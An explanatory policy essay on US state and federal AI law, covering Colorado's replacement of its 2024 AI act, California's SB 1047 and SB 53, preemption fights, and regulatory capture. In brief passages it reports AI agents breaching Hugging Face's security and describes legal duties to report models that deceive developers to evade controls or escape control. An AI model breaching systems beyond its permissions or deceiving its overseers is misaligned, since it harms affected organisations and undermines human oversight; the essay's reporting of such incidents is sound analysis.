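Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered far more than hiring. It required both the companies that build AI systems ("developers") and those that use them ("deployers") to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by high-risk systems. If a company took the steps specified in the law, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

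In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 act with Senate Bill 26-189, which covers "automated decision-making technology" instead of high-risk AI. The table below compares the two laws.

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI that assists an important decision and could change its outcome | Software that processes personal data, if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
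| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| What developers tell deployers | Uses, training data, limits, and how they tested for and reduced discrimination | Uses, training data, limits, instructions and important updates |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers must have one | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a major change | None |
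| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Public statement on a website | Developers and deployers | None |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, the AI's role, and the types and sources of data | Within 30 days, the AI's role, and more about the software and data on request |
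| Correction and appeal | Correction of wrong data, and human review if technically feasible | Correction of wrong data, and human review as far as commercially reasonable |
| Chatbots | Companies must disclose that the customer is talking to AI, unless it is obvious | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with a defence for companies that find and fix violations and follow a recognised framework | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

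The 2026 law drops almost all the requirements that companies look for discrimination but keeps most of what they had to tell individuals. Discrimination by software usually shows up only in results for a whole group. A woman whose loan application fails can now learn that software scored her, see which kinds of data it used and correct a wrong income figure, but nothing she receives will show whether the software rejects women twice as often as men. Under the 2024 law, the lender would have had to check for such discrimination every year and report any it found to the attorney general.

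Colorado kept the notices to individuals but dropped the notices to the regulator, so the attorney general's office also loses reports that would have taught it how such software fails. Supporters of laws on present harms had hoped regulators would get this kind of practice, and Casper and colleagues would count the reports as process regulation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming that the new law needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

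In other ways the 2026 law is more demanding. The 2024 law offered human review without defining it, while the 2026 law requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, looks at the relevant evidence and doesn't simply accept the software's answer. It also provides that developers can be liable under state discrimination law when a customer uses their product as intended, and that courts must divide the fault between developer and customer.

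The 2026 law also voids contract clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto the other party, so a vendor can no longer make an employer pay whenever the vendor's software discriminates. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately. If people sue, developers will have a financial reason to test for bias, though no duty to. But someone has to discover the discrimination before suing, and the new law makes that harder by ending the yearly assessments and reports.

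Holland & Knight also points to special treatment for insurers, lenders, schools, medical devices and health-care organisations, which it calls missing or underdeveloped in the 2024 law. Some of this corrects a nuisance. For example, a lender that already sends the notice federal law requires after refusing a loan doesn't have to send a second one if the first contains the same information. Dropping the 90-day reports is harder to defend as a correction, because they would have cost little and only a company that had already found discrimination would have had to describe it.

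### Who wanted the change

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law "with reservations" and urged legislators to improve it significantly before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. A month later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, promised businesses in a joint letter that they would revise it. The legislature's documents from December 2024 include a copy of the law marked up with changes proposed by BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies.

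Agreeing on the changes took much longer. A bill to narrow the law failed in May 2025. At a special session that August, legislators again couldn't settle on a replacement and only moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over its AI Act. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the company claimed that the law was unconstitutional because it violated free speech, interfered with commerce between states, and denied the company due process and equal protection. Its main objection was that developers would have to rebuild their models to match the state's preferred opinions.

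The Justice Department asked on 24 April 2026 to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law. It had never intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). President Trump had already criticised Colorado's law by name in his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex, and by excusing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The 2024 act's definition of algorithmic discrimination does exclude the use of AI solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The disparate impact argument would also threaten other state laws that judge companies by the effects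 of their software, such as Illinois's HB 3773.

The court didn't rule on these arguments before the legislature acted. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might replace the law. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. Legislators had failed to agree for two years, but Digital Policy Alert dates the replacement bill to 1 May, its passage to 12 May and the governor's signature to 14 May.

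It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024, and the parties' joint request to the court shows that they already thought a replacement was possible. The law's June start date would have forced a decision anyway. But the lawsuit made it riskier to leave the law unchanged. Weiser was also a half-hearted defender of the law, since Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes him as already sceptical of it.

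Rodriguez sponsored both laws and blamed company money and the Trump administration for the failure of the first. Only Democrats sponsored the 2024 law, but several Republicans also sponsored its replacement. ColoradoBiz reports that business leaders presented the new law as good for the state's economy and that Polis called it "a model for the rest of the country". When the first law passed, Rodriguez had hoped it would be a model too.

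### Rules still to come

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. By then the attorney general must adopt rules on what companies tell people after an unfavourable decision, and on how people can correct their data and ask for human review. Adopting the rules requires public notice, written comments and at least one hearing, so companies may learn the final details only shortly before they have to comply. Attorney General Weiser's last term ends the same month, so his successor will decide how strictly to enforce the rules.

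The lawsuit may resume at about the same time. Under the agreement Jenner & Block describes, xAI would ask for an injunction after the attorney general finished making rules, and he would not enforce the act against xAI in the meantime. That agreement concerned the 2024 law, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the case could still delay the 2026 law. The new law has no duty to prevent disparate impact and no exception for diversity, which were most of what the Justice Department attacked.

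The 2026 act replaces the 2024 law's text only from 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the 2024 duties applied for the second half of 2026. It is therefore not quite right to say, as people often do, that the 2024 law was repealed before it took effect. However, only the attorney general could enforce it, and Squire Patton Boggs already considered it "effectively frozen" in May. Companies had little reason to build a risk-management programme for a law that would be replaced after six months.

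Colorado's new law also has to solve the problem that New York City met, since companies will again decide for themselves whether it covers them. Three differences should help:

- Colorado's test is wider. The employer that gave the software's score 35% of the weight escapes an audit in New York City, but in Colorado that score would surely be more than a trivial factor.
- Colorado's attorney general may write examples and presumptions to clarify the test, and companies must keep records for three years that he can ask for.
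- A rejected applicant in Colorado gets an explanation within 30 days without having to search for it.

People could still fail to find the notice required before a decision, because a company can satisfy the duty with a public notice or a link. Students in the Cornell study often gave up their search after clicking through 17 to 19 pages of an employer's website.

Colorado's new law gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, but this provision expires in 2030 unless legislators vote to keep it. The provision also requires yearly enforcement reports from January 2028, so only two are due before it expires. If the reports show no cases, that could mean that companies comply or that nobody is checking, and the attorney general would have to explain how the office looks for violations for readers to tell which.

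### Did other states copy Colorado?

Colorado's act, the best-known American law on high-risk AI, drew on a Connecticut bill that was never enacted. The 2024 bill, SB 2 by the state senator James Maroney, would have put similar duties on the developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Connecticut's Senate passed it that spring, but the House never voted on it after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat like Maroney, signalled a veto. The Senate passed another version in 2025, and the House again didn't vote.

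In early 2025 Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, which used the same main terms as Colorado's AI law and put similar duties on developers and deployers, but defined high-risk systems more narrowly. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March. He thought it would burden the AI industry, especially smaller companies, and that existing laws on discrimination and privacy already protected consumers.

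The first draft of Texas's AI bill, from December 2024, followed Colorado's law by including a category of high-risk systems, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. The version enacted in June 2025, HB 149, dropped all three for private companies. It bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and states that a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. The ban would rarely cover hiring software that learns to prefer men from a company's past decisions, since nobody intended that result.

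The laws therefore address the same problem in very different ways. Illinois judges employers by the effects of their software, while Texas judges companies by their intent. New York City requires figures but sets no standard, and Colorado relies on notices and its existing discrimination law. These differences should help show which approach works, if somebody collects the evidence. The Illinois and Texas laws both took effect on 1 January 2026, so within a few years researchers may be able to compare the number of complaints and lawsuits in each state.

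The legal category of "high-risk system" has shrunk in the United States. CSMaP found that dozens of bills on algorithmic discrimination failed in 2025, and after Colorado's repeal, apparently no state imposes a general duty of care on companies to prevent it. Concern about such discrimination has spread further than the category, since HB 3773 bans discrimination by AI without mentioning high-risk systems.

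Colorado's new law also borrows terms from California, whose privacy regulator adopted rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in 2025. Businesses must comply with those rules from 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's law takes effect. Both define the technology as something that processes personal information and "uses computation", and both rely on notices and individual rights. Colorado has moved from treating AI mainly as a discrimination problem towards treating it as a question of consumer information. Chesterman had observed that AI regulation tends to follow data-protection law, and Colorado seems to have done so after first taking a different approach.

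### How much lock-in these laws show

The laws that required little of companies survived, while the one that required a lot was gone within two years. Flynn and Clark didn't predict this pattern. Three places are too few to support a general rule, and they differ in size, politics and aims.

Local Law 144 is the clearest example of a known fault that persisted. By early 2024 researchers had explained how employers could exempt themselves from the law, and nearly two years later the Comptroller was still finding violations that the city had missed. The law survived partly because it cost employers so little that few had reason to campaign for repeal. This fits Freitas-Groff's view that policies last because people stop paying attention to them. Such a weak law does limited damage, though it may persuade applicants and legislators that somebody is checking the software. Illinois's first law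 was also weak, but legislators could add a stronger one because the old law had no powerful defenders and hindered no one.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have been expensive, so it had determined opponents before it had any beneficiaries. Ragusa found that Congress mostly repeals laws when a change of party gives it the chance, but Colorado repealed this one with the same party holding the governorship and both chambers throughout. That should reassure people who fear lock-in, since a legislature was able to remove an AI law quickly. The repeal doesn't show that legislators can learn from a mistake, as klevanoff hoped, because the duties to assess and report discrimination disappeared before anybody could measure whether they prevented any.

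If this pattern holds, a premature law that burdens wealthy companies is less likely to become permanent than critics feared, but a useless law could stay for decades. This should worry both supporters and critics of early regulation, because companies fight expensive rules whether or not the rules are good.

Some of the 2024 law's vocabulary survives in SB 26-189, which still uses "consequential decision", "developer" and "deployer". The new law also still covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services, and drops only legal services. Colorado's officials will therefore keep looking for AI's dangers in much the same areas, although the duties in those areas have changed completely. This is the closest the Colorado case comes to the lock-in of a framing.

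But most of the fields on the 2024 law's list come from civil-rights and consumer law that is decades older than modern AI, and they cover many of the company and government decisions that matter most to people. Without the 2024 law, legislators in 2026 might well have written the same list. Showing that the law had fixed the framing would require an example of a harm that Colorado's legislators wanted to address but left out because it didn't fit a consequential decision, and so far there is no clear one.

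## Did early laws crowd out later laws on catastrophic risk?

If Colorado's law and others like it had locked in a view of AI as a problem of biased hiring and lending, later bills on catastrophic risk would probably have failed or become rules about particular uses. States have considered enough of these bills since 2024 to test this prediction.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first such bill to reach a governor's desk. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, at a cost of over $100 million. According to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down before starting to train it. The developer couldn't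 have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped most of the duties. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The state doesn't prescribe what the framework has to achieve, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little in it.

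New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The table gives it in its final form.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, or expensive fine-tuning of such a model | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Over 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
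| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
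| Harm covered | Mass casualties from weapons, or mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or autonomous crimes, and comparable harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control | Closely follows SB 53 |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. New York's legislature also wanted larger penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated them down.

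SB 53's definitions leave out some near misses. A developer must report an incident if a model causes death or injury by escaping control, or if a catastrophic harm actually happens. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 killed nobody and presumably did far less than $1 billion of damage, so whether SB 53 required a report probably depends on what counts as deception. SB 1047 would have covered any incident in which a model acted without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

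States have since moved back towards outside checks. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, with annual audits from 2028. In California, SB 813 and AB 1405 reached Governor Newsom that September. SB 813 began as a plan for private bodies to certify developers' safety measures, and AB 1405 began as a state register of AI auditors. Such a register could serve both kinds of law, since auditors who test hiring software for bias need checking, as do those who inspect frontier models.

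### What the veto owed to harms-focused laws

One of Newsom's (2024) objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. This objection reflects the use-based view of AI regulation, which Colorado had adopted four months earlier.

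Newsom also noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. Those bills helped him show that he was acting on AI even as he vetoed a safety bill. This is the best evidence in the message that laws on present harms made it easier to reject one on catastrophe. But he signed them in the same month as the veto, so they can't be the early laws that people had warned about. California's broad bill on automated decisions, AB 2930, had died in the legislature a month before, while SB 1047 passed.

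His other reasons had nothing to do with present harms. He feared that regulating only the largest models would give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about holding back innovation. He also rejected waiting for a major catastrophe before acting, so he evidently did not think of AI only as a discrimination problem.

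SB 53 is a better test of how much the use-based objection mattered, because Newsom signed it even though it has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and also takes no account of whether a model is used in a hospital or a video game. The duties and penalties had changed much more than the framing. He may have sincerely preferred use-based rules in 2024, but that preference didn't stop him from signing a model-based law a year later.

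### Where SB 53 got its design

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the California Report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. The parts of the EU AI Act that the committee's analysis discusses are the threshold for general-purpose models and the ways the EU can look beyond it, so the Act influenced California through its rules on models rather than its rules on uses.

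Legislators did bend SB 53 before passing it, to meet the objections of its opponents. They:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

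None of these changes moved the bill towards discrimination or consumer protection. The business groups that wanted further amendments complained about large fines for paperwork errors and about the exemption for small companies with powerful models. They didn't ask for a law on hiring or lending instead.

The last change matters most for lock-in. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its computing threshold from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature has to pass them. Leicht argued in 2025 that SB 1047's threshold would already have struggled to identify the most advanced models. SB 53 partly deals with this by counting reinforcement learning and other training after the first run toward its threshold, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If developers find another way around the threshold,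 California will need a new law to respond. Opponents of a burdensome frontier law thus made California's law harder to correct, and earlier laws on present harms had no part in that.

The list of SB 53's supporters also counts against the idea of rivalry. The California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction backed the bill alongside the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Groups that worry mainly about jobs or children evidently didn't think a law on catastrophic risk would hurt their own causes.

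### The danger from federal preemption

Laws on present harms could still lead Congress to override frontier laws. The more rules states pass on hiring, lending and chatbots, the easier it is for companies to complain of a "patchwork" and ask for one national rule. A broad federal ban on state AI laws would remove laws on catastrophic risk too, although they were a small part of the patchwork. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that depends on the assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption.

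Critics of state AI laws favoured Colorado's as an example from the start. When Governor Polis signed it in 2024, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. No state had a frontier law yet, and the moratorium would have covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which legislators were still writing. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, though Leicht thought the fight had been much closer than that.

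Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order that singled out Colorado's law, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy under which federal law would override statutes like Colorado's where the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

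These attacks apply much more to Colorado's law than to California's SB 53, because SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety practices and doesn't regulate their models' answers. A court could agree with the FTC about Colorado and still uphold SB 53. But xAI also claimed that Colorado's law interfered with interstate commerce, and if a court had accepted that claim before Colorado replaced the law, frontier laws would have been vulnerable too.

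The administration has also opposed frontier laws directly. Utah's HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, used the same thresholds as SB 53 and added child protection plans for popular chatbots. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Unlike Colorado's law, the bill contained no duty to prevent discrimination, so the White House apparently had other reasons to oppose state AI laws.

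### From a freeze to a floor

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They proposed to freeze state laws on AI development for three years and to require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The freeze covered only laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to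 get state measures struck down.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. The bill would therefore limit states on the subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but leave most rules on hiring and lending alone. This partly supports the expectation that harms-focused laws would survive at the expense of frontier laws, but the bill would replace the state frontier laws with a national one.

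In November Trahan proposed a weaker form of preemption, called a floor. State laws that protect people more than the federal law would remain in force, and the federal law would override weaker ones. Somebody would still have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, a state requires faster incident reports than Congress does but from fewer companies.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and neither majority is near the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto. So a federal law will need Republican votes, and Republicans may want full preemption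 in return.

The administration has meanwhile turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't preempt state law, though companies could cite it as a reason for states not to act. California's SB 53 lets a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal standard instead, but only if that standard is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. An accord about controls and auditors is unlikely to qualify.

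In early December 2026, no federal statute barred states from regulating AI. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses most, while EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia suggested that Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He still plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah, presumably because Congress hasn't passed one.

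### Crowding out or separate tracks

The strongest argument that early laws crowded out later ones is about alliances more than legal texts. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that AI safety groups joined child safety groups, unions and populists to defeat the 2025 moratorium and then couldn't easily leave that alliance. When the Great American AI Act offered federal rules on frontier AI in exchange for preemption, most of their allies would never have accepted the trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan that didn't mention the draft's safety measures, and one used images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. On this account, people defending state laws on present harms helped defeat a federal law on catastrophic risk.

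Leicht admits he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass. The safety groups were betting that a better offer would come, and so far the terms have improved, from a three-year freeze in June to a floor in November. But they have no federal law yet, and the floor may not survive negotiations with Republicans. The alliance deserves some credit for the frontier laws that states have passed, since a ten-year moratorium would have prevented them.

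The state record better fits the view that laws on present harms and laws on catastrophic risk move on separate tracks. Before Illinois and New York passed frontier laws, Illinois had a state law on hiring software and New York City had a local one, so such laws evidently don't rule out a frontier law. California enacted SB 53 even though it had failed to pass a broad law on automated decisions. But these are three large states run by Democrats, which tend to regulate more in general, so it's unclear from their record whether the early laws helped or hindered. Colorado has no frontier law, and its legislators spent two years arguing about how to repair their first AI law. That may have taken time and goodwill away from other AI bills, though nobody has shown that a frontier bill was waiting.

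Researchers could compare how frontier bills fare in states with and without earlier AI laws, after adjusting for party control and the size of the local AI industry. A few more legislative sessions might provide enough cases. Interviews with Newsom's staff could show whether the dozen bills he signed in September 2024 made the veto easier or whether he only cited them when explaining it.

Congress may provide a clearer test in 2027. A federal floor would remove the conflict that Leicht describes, because safety groups could support federal frontier rules without giving up their allies' state laws. If the alliance backs such a bill and it passes, the dispute over preemption will only have delayed a federal frontier law. If the bill fails because Republicans insist on also overriding state discrimination laws, the early laws will have crowded out a law on catastrophic risk, as critics feared,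 though few critics predicted it would happen this way.

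## Did early rules serve the largest companies?

Many people who feared early AI rules also feared regulatory capture, because a law can last when the companies it covers come to like it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual reasoning. Legislators who know they don't understand a technology turn to people who do, and many of those people work for the dominant companies. A legislature in a hurry may then pass rules that suit those companies and burden everyone else.

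The accusation usually runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Large companies asked for regulation. Public statements can show this, though not why the companies asked.
- Large companies shaped the text. Showing this takes successive drafts and a record of what the companies requested. Even a close match isn't proof, because somebody else may have wanted the same change.
- The rules hurt smaller rivals. Showing this takes a law in force and figures on costs, new entrants or market shares.

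### The licensing proposal of 2023

The best-known request came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a Senate hearing in May 2023. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain capability level and could revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests, for example of whether a model can copy itself and escape. He thought a licensing threshold based on computing power would be easiest, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. The licence would apply to future systems approaching human-level ability, not to the models of 2023.

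Two people at the hearing warned of regulatory capture. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, said heavy requirements could keep small companies out while achieving nothing else. Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, didn't want a new agency either. She wanted rules on particular uses of AI, so even the two companies represented at the hearing disagreed.

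Senator John Kennedy invited the witnesses to write the rules as "queen or king for a day", then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer them. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

OpenAI was also already doing some of what Altman proposed. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he described more than six months of testing before the release of GPT-4, including an outside evaluation of whether it could take certain actions autonomously. A licence that required similar tests would have cost OpenAI little extra. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) thought that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to match it.

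Altman did say that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that start-ups and open-source developers should have room to work. This only partly answers Marcus, because a start-up far below the threshold isn't yet a serious rival to OpenAI. A licence would matter most to a company about to catch up, and the wait for approval might hurt it more than the fee, since models go out of date within months.

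Investors and open-source developers accused OpenAI of trying to shut out competition. Wei and colleagues point out that some of these critics had interests of their own. Those critics included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving its models away. Strict licensing would have threatened both businesses.

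Congress never created the licence. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he urged the country to "not make a silly mistake", and Fortune (2025) noted how far he had moved from his 2023 position. The licensing episode is good evidence that a large company asked for regulation, but it can't show that licensing harmed rivals, because nobody ever had to apply for a licence.

### What OpenAI asked for in Europe

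OpenAI had taken a different position in private a year earlier. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) uses documents that Time obtained through freedom of information requests. OpenAI staff met European Commission officials in June 2022, a month after France proposed extending some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. In September, OpenAI argued in a seven-page paper sent to officials that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system".

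Time compared these requests with what it called the final text, but that was the version Parliament adopted in June 2023. The Act that became law in 2024 differs from it:

| What OpenAI wanted in 2022 | What the 2024 Act does |
|---|---|
| General-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default | They don't, but their developers have separate duties, which are heavier for the most capable models |
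| Drop an amendment making AI high-risk if its text or images could "falsely appear" to be human work | The Act has no such rule, but developers must make AI-generated content detectable |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check | Systems that only do preparatory or narrow procedural work are generally exempt, unless they profile people |
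| Let developers make safety updates quickly, without a new official assessment | Changes that a developer planned and documented beforehand need no new assessment, as in the 2021 proposal |

Sarah Chander, a campaigner at European Digital Rights, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". She was largely right about high-risk status. It is harder to show that OpenAI caused the changes, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, and it is sensible for a law about risky uses to exempt software that only drafts exam questions. OpenAI also didn't escape regulation. It told Time that it supported a separate category for foundation models, and that category became the basis for binding duties, despite later opposition from France, Germany and Italy.

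The documents are better evidence that large companies shaped the text than anything from the licensing debate, but OpenAI was asking for weaker rules. Weaker rules can still disadvantage small companies if they shift the work onto them. Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever applies AI to a high-risk use, rather than on the company that built the model, which is often larger. Under that division, a start-up that turns OpenAI's model into a hiring tool must meet the high-risk duties itself, using technical information that OpenAI has to provide. This isn't unreasonable, since the start-up knows what its product is for, but it gives large developers a reason to favour use-based rules regardless of whether they work best.

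### Company positions on American bills

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with the subject instead. Anthropic asked for amendments, including dropping a planned state agency and restricting lawsuits over safety practices that hadn't yet caused harm. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, accepted some of them, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, backed the bill. The amendments Wiener accepted from Anthropic are a fairly clear case of a company changing an American frontier AI bill, and they too made the bill less strict.

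Companies were friendlier to SB 53, the lighter law that replaced it. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, noting that it would formalise what leading developers already did. This fits the motive the former staffer described, but a company that thinks its own safety practices are good would also be likely to endorse it. The month before, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European arrangements. SB 53 does something similar for incident reports, but many business groups had also complained about conflicting rules.

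By September 2026 OpenAI wanted a stricter law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements, with independent assessments and incident reports. He listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws OpenAI had supported. He also endorsed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (outside assessors and auditors), SB 1119 (children's use of companion chatbots) and AB 1864 (screening orders for synthetic genes).

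OpenAI had declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also wanted companies to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached. OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face's security two months earlier, so the rule would have applied to OpenAI.

He would limit the national law to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and exempt start-ups and researchers. A company trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to ask for this exemption. But he also wanted the frontier labs to begin writing common standards at once, with or without the government, and hoped that some of OpenAI's work on monitoring and incident reports would inform federal policy. If Congress later copies those standards, the largest companies will have decided what counts as safe, which could protect them from stricter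 rules.

Election spending, by contrast, has mostly favoured lighter regulation. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those it considered hostile to technology. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in pledges. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to back candidates who favour lighter rules.

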